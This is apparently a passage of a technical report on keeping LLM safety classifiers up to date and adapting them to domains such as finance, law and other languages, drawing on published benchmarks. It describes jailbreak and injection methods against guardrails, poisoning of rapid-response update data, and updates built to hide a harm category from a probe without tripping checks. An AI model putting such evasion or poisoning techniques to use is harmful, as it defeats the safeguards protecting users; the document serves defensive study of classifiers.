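Harmless prompts can't reveal every problem with an update. Shire and Kim also trained updates designed to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three target categories, three of five attempts cut recall by at least 10 points without triggering the AUROC check or a check on stored harmless prompts. A set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss in all three. The team devised that check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it. It covers only the categories in the set and works only while the prompts stay secret.

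## Keeping a classifier up to date

Recalibration can restore a classifier's false-positive rate, but it can't make the classifier recognise attacks or harms that it currently misses. To fix that, the operator has to update the classifier itself. An update has six steps, and the options for each step vary in the resources they need.

| Step | Cheap option | Costlier option | What the extra cost buys |
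|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a miss | Wait for reports | Monitor all traffic automatically | Attacks that nobody reports |
| Confirm it | Trust the classifier's own verdicts | Have people review each new threat | Fewer wrong or planted labels |
| Make training examples | Use only the attacks observed | Generate variants and harmless look-alikes | Better recall on altered attacks, fewer false positives |
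| Retrain | Edit the written policy, or train a few weights | Train again from the base model on all stored data | Less forgetting |
| Check for lost abilities | Rerun one benchmark | Keep a separate test set for each earlier threat | Evidence of which ability has declined |
| Release | Replace the old version at once | Run the new version silently, then for a few users | Early warning of mistakes |

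Three published systems automate much of this cycle. Piet and colleagues retrain their detector every week on its own classifications. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a small update whenever an unfamiliar input arrives. Ming and colleagues' system for Sangfor's commercial guardrail generates new training data for each confirmed threat, then retrains the whole model.

### Noticing a miss

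The easiest way for developers to learn what a classifier misses is to let outsiders find it. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme and credits government testers in the US and UK with finding blind spots that led to targeted improvements in its filters. But outsiders need somewhere to send their findings. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes for jailbreaks.

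Automatic monitors need a signal other than the classifier's own verdicts. AdaptiveGuard measures how unfamiliar an input is. It compares the activations for the input, *f*(*x*), with the average activations for the safe and unsafe training examples:

distance to class *c* = √[(*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average activation for class c, and Σ describes how much the activations normally vary, so a deviation counts for more where they usually vary little. The system takes the smaller of the two distances and triggers an update if that distance is above the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.

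Yang and colleagues tested this trigger on 1,050 harmful prompts disguised in ten known ways and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would have about 35,000 false triggers daily.

Ming and colleagues use a different novelty score to look for new categories of harm. A separate model turns each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance to the ten most similar training examples:

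novelty(*x*) = (1 ÷ 10) × sum of [1 − cosine similarity(*x*, neighbour)]

The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores that training examples get when compared with one another. About 1% of traffic that resembles the training data will therefore exceed it. To keep alerts manageable, the system groups similar conversations and alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 members, so a harm that appears five times won't trigger an alert.

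Customers report most of the new harm categories. Sangfor's staff collect examples of new disguises from clients, internal red-teaming, research papers and security forums, because they consider automatic detection of such open-ended techniques unreliable.

#### Harms in ordinary language

A trigger that fires on unusual inputs will miss a new harm if the wording is ordinary. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats from Sangfor's traffic. Two were categories of misinformation, one covering false claims about which country a territory belongs to and the other covering dangerous safety advice. The trigger never fired on either, so the classifier never adapted, and its F1 scores stayed at 18.80 and 70.05 out of 100.

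The trigger fired on the other four threats, although it flagged only 20–60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues were testing AdaptiveGuard as a rival to their own system, but they helped it by letting it train on the whole batch once the trigger fired, including the unflagged examples.

#### Looking for effects instead

The second part of Piet and colleagues' design, active monitoring, looks for jailbreaks by what they do. It has four steps:

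1. A moderation service checks the main model's answers, and the monitor keeps only the prompts that drew harmful ones.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text, each for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small model.
4. It counts the types of harm in the answers. Five or more means that the text is a universal jailbreak.

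Counting types of harm helps exclude prompts that only work for one request. If the small model ignores the substitutions and keeps answering the original request, all ten answers contain the same type of harm.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers. For the two automated methods absent from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of such jailbreaks, while the weekly retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. The monitor needs up to ten extra model runs for each suspicious prompt and works only after the main model has answered, so it is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking attacks.

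### Confirming the miss and labelling new data

Self-training retrains a classifier on its own labels without human confirmation. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of human-labelled prompts, then used it to label the next week's prompts. They added all of these to the training data with the detector's labels and retrained. They repeated this every week for nine months.

At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the average miss rate was about 4% without retraining and 0.3% with self-training. Weekly retraining on human labels also gave 0.3%, so in this test human labels did not improve on self-training.

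Self-training works when a new attack resembles old ones closely enough for the current detector to catch it. The attack then enters the training data with the right label, and the detector learns its new features. But an attack that the detector misses enters the data labeled harmless. For the two automated methods, this would have happened to about nine in ten effective attacks.

The dataset probably made self-training look easier than it would be in practice. It reuses a small number of jailbreak texts, so many later tests contain jailbreaks that the detector had already labelled correctly.

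Self-training also did worse with less initial data or a weaker model. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with weekly retraining.

| Detector | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, one month of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same model, one week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Same model with only its final layer trained, one month of initial labels | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
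| Model about a third of the size, one month of initial labels | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |

In the two middle rows, self-training did slightly worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Those differences are small enough to be chance, since each result comes from one run. The gap between using the detector's own labels and using human labels in the last row is much larger, at about five points.

Retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also removed the benefit. Recall was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

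An operator who can't label everything by hand can ask people to check only a selection. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for the guardrail on its customer-facing AI agents. A stronger model judges each sampled interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then check the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

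At Sangfor, people confirm every new threat. This takes about two hours and produces a description of the threat, a statement of what does and doesn't count, and at least 30 examples. All the later steps use these materials, so a mistake in the statement would affect both the training data and the checks on it.

### Making examples from a few attacks

A developer may have only one example of a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether that is enough. They took six jailbreak methods and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then made up to 1,000 attempts per method to write similar attacks with different harmful requests. The team used the results, along with harmless prompts, to adapt the defence in five ways:

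- fine-tuning a guard model, in this case Llama Guard 2
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts
- writing text-matching rules
- adding the five most similar known attacks to the guard's instructions
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning worked best. It reduced the success rate of new attacks made with the same methods by 99.6%, and that of variants the researchers had altered by 93.6%. Text-matching rules did nearly as well on the original methods but much worse on the variants. They are useful as a stopgap until a better update is ready.

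Across both tests, 12% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on the observed examples alone, compared with 1.3% after fine-tuning on the full set of generated examples. Using a more capable model to write the generated examples helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

Peng and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, so the improvement did not come from flagging more prompts overall. Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but the team acknowledges that drawing the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat probably helped keep the increase small.

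Patches for a single exploit call for caution because classifiers can perform differently on original and altered attacks. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic updated the classifier. The company says the new version blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia, but this figure doesn't measure how often the classifier would block a modified version.

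Rapid response also works only if someone notices the first successful attacks and those attacks do limited damage. Fixing the classifier afterwards is too late if a single harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

Ming and colleagues take about five hours to generate the paired examples for one threat and another three to check and select them. Staff had to take over only one of Sangfor's 15 threats, the attack in a less widely used language, after the generators twice failed to produce adequate data for it.

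### Retraining without forgetting

If the classifier reads a written policy, the operator may not need to retrain it. Uber's guardrail uses a list of permitted purposes for each agent. Pal and colleagues revised the lists once after studying the guardrail's errors. Detection of requests outside an agent's purpose rose from 83.3% to 93.5%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 3.6%. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the errors that guided the revision came from the same benchmark.

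Detection of adversarial requests rose only from 96.8% to 97.0%. A clearer policy can define which content a classifier should block, but it won't necessarily help the classifier detect that content when it is disguised.

Other updates change the model's weights, and this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes two common remedies that don't require the old training data. One is to update only some of the weights, and the other is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

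AdaptiveGuard uses a version of the first remedy called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Its classifier has only 137 million parameters, and an update on one prompt takes 0.6 seconds. For each of ten attacks, Yang and colleagues updated the classifier on one example at a time. It typically reached its best detection rate after two updates, although the hardest attack took 38.

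To measure how much the updated classifiers had forgotten, the researchers tested them on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. The median F1 was 85% after updating with LoRA and 80% after retraining all the weights. The researchers conclude that LoRA preserves old knowledge better.

The updates used only harmful prompts, so the fully retrained model may have reached its 80% F1 by learning to flag nearly everything. A classifier that flagged all 954 prompts would have a precision of 67%, perfect recall and an F1 of 80.3%. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would show whether this happened. Adding harmless prompts to each update might prevent it.

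In a further test, one AdaptiveGuard model learned all ten attacks in a row and caught every test example. But the team tested each attack only right after training the model on it, so the result doesn't show whether the model still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

A developer who has kept the old data can avoid most of this risk by retraining on all of it. Ming and colleagues retrain this way from the base model in every round, which takes about six hours on eight high-end GPUs. The F1 score on their first new threat was 96.65 when the classifier learned it and 96.24 five rounds later. Starting from the base model also lets the team discard a bad batch without leaving any trace of it in the next version. However, the training set grows with every threat.

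### Checking and releasing the new version

The Sangfor system decides what to do with a retrained classifier from its F1 scores on held-out tests:

- **Release it** if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points.
- **Generate new data** if F1 on the new threat is below 90.
- **Train it further** in all other cases, using reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than false alarms.

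If the classifier fails a second time, a person takes over.

This rule has two gaps. First, F1 can be high even when the false-positive rate is also high. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a classifier with perfect recall could flag 10.5% of the harmless ones and still score 95. Second, the rule compares each version only with the one before it. The score for an ability could fall 4 points every round, a total of 24 points after six. That did not happen at Sangfor, but comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent it.

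The extra training stage can also weaken the classifier against attacks it has not yet learned, and a rule that covers only known threats can't detect that loss. In the fifth round, the stage raised F1 on role-play attacks from 93.46 to 98.44 but lowered F1 on attacks written in mathematical notation, which the classifier had not yet learned, from 73.19 to 68.67.

Uber requires each candidate classifier to pass three test sets: clear-cut cases it must never get wrong, difficult attacks, and a sample of live traffic. Pal and colleagues also keep all the variants from one attack campaign together, in either the development data or the test data.

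After a candidate classifier passes testing, it first runs in shadow mode, where it classifies live traffic but blocks nothing. The team compares its decisions with those of the current version, without assuming that either is right. The team then enforces the candidate's decisions on a limited share of traffic and restores the previous version if something goes wrong. Shadow mode uses extra computing power and delays the fix, so an operator facing a serious attack may want to shorten it.

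Pressure to close a gap quickly can lead developers to block too much. CNAS (2026) cites Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic made cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic says its classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience. Developers should therefore look for false positives as well as missed attacks when they update a classifier.

### Results from six rounds in production

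In two months of use, the Sangfor system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Each of the six threats described in detail took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times don't include the period before anyone noticed the threat, so customers were exposed for longer than that.

F1 improved most on false claims about territory, rising from 21.56 to 98.98 by the second round. Scores on six public benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly over the six rounds, which suggests the new training did little harm to the classifier's general abilities.

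Ming and colleagues were testing their own product, and the six main test sets came mostly from Sangfor's traffic. They say these sets consist largely of prompts the guardrail had misclassified. Selecting prompts that way makes the starting scores worse than they would be on a random sample.

The team also tested the classifier on three published attack methods, using prompts they made themselves for two of them and the original researchers' data for the third. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so precision is always 100% and the F1 scores reflect recall alone:

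recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The table uses this formula to convert the published scores. It includes the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which had no training on Sangfor's new data.

| Published attack | Sangfor, before | Sangfor, after six rounds | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 60% | 89% | 44% |
| Role-play | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| Logical notation | 56% | 86% | 84% |

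The updates clearly helped with attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic. But on two of the three methods, a larger public classifier did about as well without the updates. These sets can't show which classifier flags fewer harmless prompts.

### Poisoned update data

Any system that learns from its users can also learn from attackers. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) points out that every round of updates gives attackers a chance to add malicious data. Such data can make a model forget what it had learned or prevent it from learning something new.

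An attacker may not need to control much of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies attackers who can get jailbreaks into a rapid-response system. Because the system generates several training examples from each jailbreak, 18 malicious submissions were enough to affect up to 1% of the training data.

Human confirmation helps, which is partly why Ming and colleagues keep it in their system. The team at Uber records where each example came from, removes duplicates and limits how many examples any one source can contribute. A fixed test set that no user can influence is another check. It should include harmless prompts, since an attacker may want the classifier to block legitimate users.

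### Choosing an update interval

A time-split test gives an operator the main number needed to set a schedule, which is how fast the miss rate rises at a constant false-positive rate. If the rise is roughly steady, the longest acceptable interval between updates is:

longest interval = (*M* − *m*) ÷ *d* − *L*

*M* is the highest miss rate the operator will accept, *m* is the miss rate on attacks from the time of the training data, and *d* is the monthly rise in the miss rate. *L* is the delay between collecting the data and releasing the classifier.

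Updating sooner may still save money. Suppose that each update costs *C* hours of work, each missed attack costs *h* hours, and the service receives *N* attacks a month. The interval with the lowest total cost is:

cheapest interval = √[2*C* ÷ (*N* × *d* × *h*)]

Suppose a classifier's miss rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.6 percentage points a month, close to the average rise for Piet and colleagues' fixed detector. The other numbers in this example are invented. If the operator will accept a miss rate of 4% and an update takes half a month to prepare, the longest acceptable interval between updates is (4 − 1) ÷ 0.6 − 0.5, or 4.5 months. If the service receives 1,000 attacks a month, each update takes 60 hours of work and each miss takes 5, the interval that minimizes total hours is √[(2 × 60) ÷ (1,000 × 0.006 × 5)], or two months. The operator should choose the shorter of the two intervals.

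The measured rise is uncertain, so the calculation is worth repeating with the highest plausible value. If the miss rate rises by 1.2 points a month, the longest acceptable interval in this example falls to two months. The formula is also unsuitable for harms too serious to represent with any reasonable number of hours.

Self-training may need to happen more often than either formula suggests, because the detector has to catch new attacks before it can learn from them. When Piet and colleagues started with a week of human labels, recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate was 97.3% with weekly self-training, 95.6% with monthly self-training, and 95.5% with self-training every two months, the same as with no retraining. Retraining on human labels instead gave recall of at least 99.6% at all three intervals. When they started with a full month of human labels, weekly and monthly self-training did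 equally well on the last month of data.

Neither formula covers a sudden new attack. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, within six hours of starting to test it. An operator therefore needs a way to release emergency updates between scheduled ones.

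## Matching the classifier to its deployment domain

A bank's guardrail can be trained on recent jailbreaks and still let through a plainly worded request for help misstating the value of the bank's assets. General safety data contain few such requests, and retraining on newer attacks doesn't add them. A classifier fits its domain if it can handle the vocabulary, rules and input formats of the service where it runs.

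### How a domain changes the task

A classifier can miss a harmful request when the harm depends on the technical meaning of a word. *ExpGuard*, which presents a guardrail for finance, medicine and law, gives the example of a request for ways to obscure large "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk, so hiding one makes a firm look sounder than it is.

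Ordinary professional questions can also look harmful. For example, a medical service may want to block sexual content without blocking discussion of anatomy (Hoover, Baherwani et al., 2025, *DynaGuard*).

A deployment's own rules can prohibit things that general lists of harms leave out. Hoover and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which became legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Offering a refund isn't violent, hateful or criminal, so a general guardrail would allow it. Describing the rules to a general guardrail may not help much. When Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 an extra unsafe category for violations of custom rules, its F1 on their test was only 13.1%.

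A model's answer can break a rule even when the user's question doesn't. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, found this in 2.9% of 1,020 expert-labelled financial exchanges. An input filter checks only the question, so it can't catch these violations no matter how well it is matched to the domain.

The form of the input matters too. Users may write in another language, and the system may add retrieved documents or the output of software tools. PIGuard, for example, missed nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo's tool output. Inputs can also be longer than those a classifier was trained on. ExpGuard was trained on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and a long contract would exceed that.

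### Three measurements of fit

1. **False positives on real traffic.** The operator runs the classifier on a few thousand consecutive requests, and people who know the domain review those it flags. If it flags 60 of 3,000 requests and 55 of those are harmless, the false-positive rate is about 1.8%. Reviewers don't need to read the other 2,940, because the few harmful requests among them barely change the result.

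2. **Recall on harmful cases that experts have labelled.** Real traffic contains too few of these, so experts have to write or collect them. The cases should include violations of the operator's own rules as well as general harms in the domain's vocabulary.

3. **Loss of recall under attack, in and out of the domain.** The operator takes general and domain requests that the classifier catches in plain form and disguises both groups in the same ways. Suppose that it still catches 85% of the general requests but only 50% of the domain ones. Its training on disguises has then not carried over to the domain. Harmless requests in the same disguises show whether the classifier is reacting to the disguise alone.

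The third measurement needs plain requests for comparison because disguising a request can make it easier to catch. *ExpGuard* reports that some guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, flagged more harmful domain-specific requests after certain jailbreak methods altered them. It suggests that these guardrails missed the technical meaning of the original requests but detected the unusual form of the altered ones.

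Domain labels also need checking because experts disagree about some of them. Three financial experts who labelled 1,050 exchanges for Dou and colleagues initially agreed on 86.9%. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded the 30 exchanges they still couldn't agree on. Discarding those exchanges makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases a classifier would meet in use.

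ExpGuard's test set contains 2,275 examples, but experts checked only the 964 on finance. These experts were co-authors who worked in banking. They agreed closely with the labels that language models had chosen (kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses), but they could see those labels before judging, which may have raised the agreement.

The team takes this as support for the medical and legal labels as well, but the medical labels look less certain. The three labelling models did not reach a majority on which category to assign for 8.3% of the medical prompts they labelled, compared with 2.0% of the financial ones.

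An operator's policy may also differ from the one used to label a published test. *ExpGuard* labels a question about using offshore trusts to protect assets from tax as unsafe, but a private bank might treat it as routine business. Relabelling a sample of the test under the operator's own policy would show how often the labels differ.

### Accuracy in a domain and resistance to attack

A classifier can be accurate in a domain and still be easy to fool there. The clearest evidence comes from *GuardSet-X*, in which Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, then used language models to write more than 100,000 examples. Each unsafe example has a safe counterpart on the same topic.

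Accuracy varied widely by domain. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 81.6 on cybersecurity and 13.8 on code generation. A single average over domains would be of little use to a software company choosing a classifier.

F1 can be misleading here too. Kang and colleagues conclude that smaller guardrails sometimes beat larger ones, partly because the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 (0.485) than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.423). But the smaller model's recall and precision were both close to 50% in most domains, which is about what random guessing would achieve on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

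For the attack test, the team added text to unsafe examples to mislead the guardrail about its categories, distract it with another task or override its instructions. They then refined this text with automated search. They used only examples that five leading guardrails had all flagged without the added text, and measured the share that each guardrail let through with it.

| Guardrail | Finance, F1 on plain examples | Finance, attacks that succeeded | Code, F1 on plain examples | Code, attacks that succeeded |
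|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 3.6% | 55.0 | 21.3% |
| LLM Guard | 85.9 | 33.2% | 49.0 | 99.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 85.0 | 84.2% | 64.0 | 99.0% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 76.9 | 58.8% | 56.5 | 97.0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 75.4 | 42.0% | 63.5 | 43.5% |

In finance, WildGuard and Granite Guardian had nearly the same F1 on non-adversarial examples, yet attacks succeeded about 23 times as often against Granite Guardian. On code, Granite Guardian had the best F1 of all 19 guardrails, but almost every attack got past it. An operator who chose a guardrail only by its accuracy in their domain could easily pick one that is weaker against attacks.

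WildGuard's training on disguised prompts may explain its resistance to the attacks. But the attack test contains only unsafe examples, so a guardrail that flagged anything with suspicious added text would also score well. Testing WildGuard on safe examples with the same added text would show whether it does this.

### Fine-tuning on technical vocabulary

ExpGuard's dataset has 58,928 examples, but only 22,182 of them concern finance, medicine or law. The rest are general safety examples, mostly from existing human-written datasets. The team built the domain part in five steps:

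1. A program collected about 766,000 candidate terms from Wikipedia's pages on the three fields and removed people, companies and places.
2. A language model picked out terms that could appear in harmful requests, and three annotators voted on the result, which left 2,646 terms.
3. The model wrote harmful prompts about each term, with its Wikipedia summary as background. It also wrote harmless questions from Wikipedia articles.
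4. Three models from different developers assigned each prompt to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful". The team kept a prompt only if at least two chose the same category.
5. The team removed near-duplicates and added both compliant answers and refusals.

On the test set, ExpGuard's F1 was 8.9 points higher than WildGuard's for prompts and 15.3 points higher for responses. The rates behind those scores show that the two gains should be interpreted differently. The recall figures at fixed false-positive rates are averages over the three domains.

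| Measure | Prompts, ExpGuard | Prompts, WildGuard | Responses, ExpGuard | Responses, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| Recall at the default threshold | 89.5% | 75.3% | 89.5% | 62.9% |
| False-positive rate at the default threshold | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 86.2% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 91.3% | 78.2% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

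ExpGuard's gain over WildGuard on prompts remains at every operating point. Most of its gain on responses comes from a more sensitive default threshold. The response gain disappears at a 1% false-positive rate, although this comparison is rough because the published rates imply only 124 to 204 harmless responses per domain. Aegis Defensive did better than WildGuard on responses, with an F1 of 87.2, which reduces ExpGuard's lead to 5.5 points.

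In an ablation, training ExpGuard without the domain data lowered its F1 on domain prompts from 93.3 to 85.3, but on domain responses only from 92.7 to 92.0. The domain data therefore helped ExpGuard recognise harmful prompts much more than harmful responses. A response usually spells out what a technical prompt leaves implicit, which may be why general training data was nearly enough for responses.

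The general training data kept ExpGuard accurate on general safety tasks. Its average F1 on public benchmarks was 85.7 for prompts and 78.5 for responses, close to WildGuard's 84.2 and 78.8. Without the human-written general examples, those averages fell to 81.3 and 73.9 while the domain scores hardly changed, so testing only on domain data would not have revealed the drop.

Domain training helped much less against jailbreaks. *ExpGuard* applied four attack methods to 400 general prompts and 480 domain prompts. The ExpGuard classifier had a large lead over WildGuard on plain domain prompts but did only marginally better on the disguised ones. After retraining with 270 domain jailbreaks, it clearly beat every other guardrail in the test. However, one of the four test methods had produced all 270 jailbreaks, so part of the improvement may not extend to other attacks.

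### Fine-tuning on a regulator's rules

In a regulated field, a classifier's categories can come from the rules. Dou and colleagues started from 3,120 documents published by Chinese financial regulators. A language model extracted prohibited behaviours and examples of violations, and a clustering program grouped them. Three senior experts then corrected the groups and added categories that the automatic steps had missed. The resulting taxonomy has 11 main categories, such as money laundering and foreign exchange violations, and 35 subcategories.

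The team generated almost 56,000 rule-breaking queries from these categories and rewrote most of them to make the intent less obvious. They paired each with a compliant query in similar words. For example, a question about how to fabricate financial statements became one about how to identify fabricated statements.

The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these data, then trained it further through self-play, in which the model wrote and classified new queries. It earned the highest reward for queries that it classified correctly about half the time, which concentrated training on cases near the limit of its ability.

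| Classifier | F1, queries | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |
| FinGuard without self-play | 84.13 | 84.71 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B (general model) | 78.68 | 64.08 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 84.4 | 47.2 |

Flagging every test query as unsafe gives an F1 of 84.4 (last row), because 72.9% of the queries are unsafe. Only the finished FinGuard scores higher. F1 alone doesn't show how many compliant questions FinGuard blocks, so an operator would need to measure that on real traffic. The response result is stronger evidence, since only 30.9% of the responses are unsafe. On responses, FinGuard leads the general model by 21 points and the best rival, Qwen3Guard in strict mode, by 12.

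FinGuard's training data cover only finance, and its results on general benchmarks are mixed. Its average F1 across them was 81.00 for queries and 82.37 for responses, slightly above the model it started from but below Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which scored 86.78 and 85.91. FinGuard beat some older guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, but an operator would still do better to run it alongside a strong general guardrail than alone. ExpGuard's results suggest that adding general examples to the training set could narrow the gap.

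The same method can adapt a classifier to one institution's rules. Dou and colleagues ran self-play on the rules in ten policy documents from sources outside the training data, then tested the classifier on 100 unsafe queries written by experts. F1 rose from 68.42 to 93.62 without any human-labelled training examples. Since all the test queries were unsafe, these scores mean the classifier caught 52 of them before and 88 after. A classifier that had only started flagging more queries of every kind, including safe ones, would show the same improvement.

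None of this shows that FinGuard withstands attackers. The team rewrote queries to hide their intent, but only in ways specific to finance, and says it didn't test the classifier against general-purpose jailbreaks.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard to apply an operator's written policy. They used 40,000 examples with custom policies and 40,000 from general safety datasets, followed by reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. DynaGuard can write out its reasoning first or answer immediately, and its F1 was only 1.3 points lower when it answered immediately.

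Later papers report weaknesses in DynaGuard. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on DynaGuard's own benchmark and measured a recall of 68.9% and an F1 of 77.3. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that DynaGuard flagged about 9% of compliant conversations. The AdaGuard classifier, which is newer and names the rule a conversation breaks, had a higher recall of 74.9% but a lower F1. *LPG* (2026) warns that DynaGuard has probably overfitted to the wording and order of the policies in its benchmark. An operator can check for this by rewording the policy and counting how many verdicts change.

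Long policies with interacting rules are much harder for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. The table gives the share of cases in which a model identified every broken rule and no others.

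| Model and method | Independent rules | Interacting rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard, 8B, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard, 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

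Judging every rule correctly is a stricter standard than blocking requires, since noticing one broken rule is often enough to block. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole set right in only 44% of cases. Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a serious concern for anyone who pastes a long legal policy into the prompt.

Judging one rule at a time recovered most of that loss for gpt-oss-safeguard, but a policy with 29 rules then takes 29 classifications. Zhang and colleagues had also placed the relevant exceptions beside each rule before the test. An operator can do similar work by writing each rule's exceptions into the rule itself.

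SafePyramid measures how accurately a model follows a policy, not how well it resists attack. The little evidence on resistance is discouraging, since Uber's clearer policies barely improved detection of adversarial requests.

### Setting a threshold for the domain

Some guardrails look useless in a domain only because their threshold is wrong for it. On ExpGuard's financial responses, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an F1 of 1.3 because its default threshold was so high that it flagged almost nothing. It still scored most harmful responses above the harmless ones, so at a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 84.3% of the harmful responses.

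Changing the threshold helps less when the classifier can't recognize harmful content in the deployment domain. On domain prompts, WildGuard's recall was 75.3% at its default threshold and 78.2% at a 5% false-positive rate, 13 points below ExpGuard's. The harmful prompts it still missed had scores too similar to those of harmless ones, and only better training or a different model could separate them.

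These thresholds come from the test set's harmless examples, which deal with sensitive topics. An operator should instead set the threshold on harmless local traffic, then measure recall on the expert-labelled cases. Kang and colleagues note that some hosted services, including Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, don't give users an explicit score, which makes it harder to set a threshold.

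### Comparing the ways to adapt

| | Fine-tuning | Written policy | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About three hours on four high-end GPUs for ExpGuard, plus making the data and expert time | No training, but the classifier reads the policy with every request | A single run over stored traffic |
| Data | About 20,000 domain examples for ExpGuard and 496,000 for FinGuard | The policy, and labelled cases to test it | A few thousand harmless local requests, and labelled harmful ones to check recall |
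| General safety | Kept up in ExpGuard, which included general data; below the best general guardrails in FinGuard, which didn't | Depends on whether the policy also covers general harms | Recall and false positives change for every type of harm at once |
| Resistance to attackers | Marginal gain for ExpGuard until it trained on domain jailbreaks; FinGuard not tested on general jailbreaks | Little evidence of improvement | More attacks caught only by accepting more false positives |

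The threshold is the easiest thing to change, so it makes sense to try it first. If recall is still too low at an acceptable false-positive rate, the next step depends on which cases the classifier misses. A written policy suits rules that are few, clear and likely to change. Fine-tuning is worth the effort when the classifier misses harm because of technical vocabulary, and the training set should then include disguised requests from the domain.

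### Language

A classifier may lose much of its accuracy when users write in a language with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten African languages. It started with questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke harmful answers. A language model wrote a short policy for each question, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. Machine translation then produced the African-language versions. The table gives F1 scores.

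| Guardrail | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard, 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

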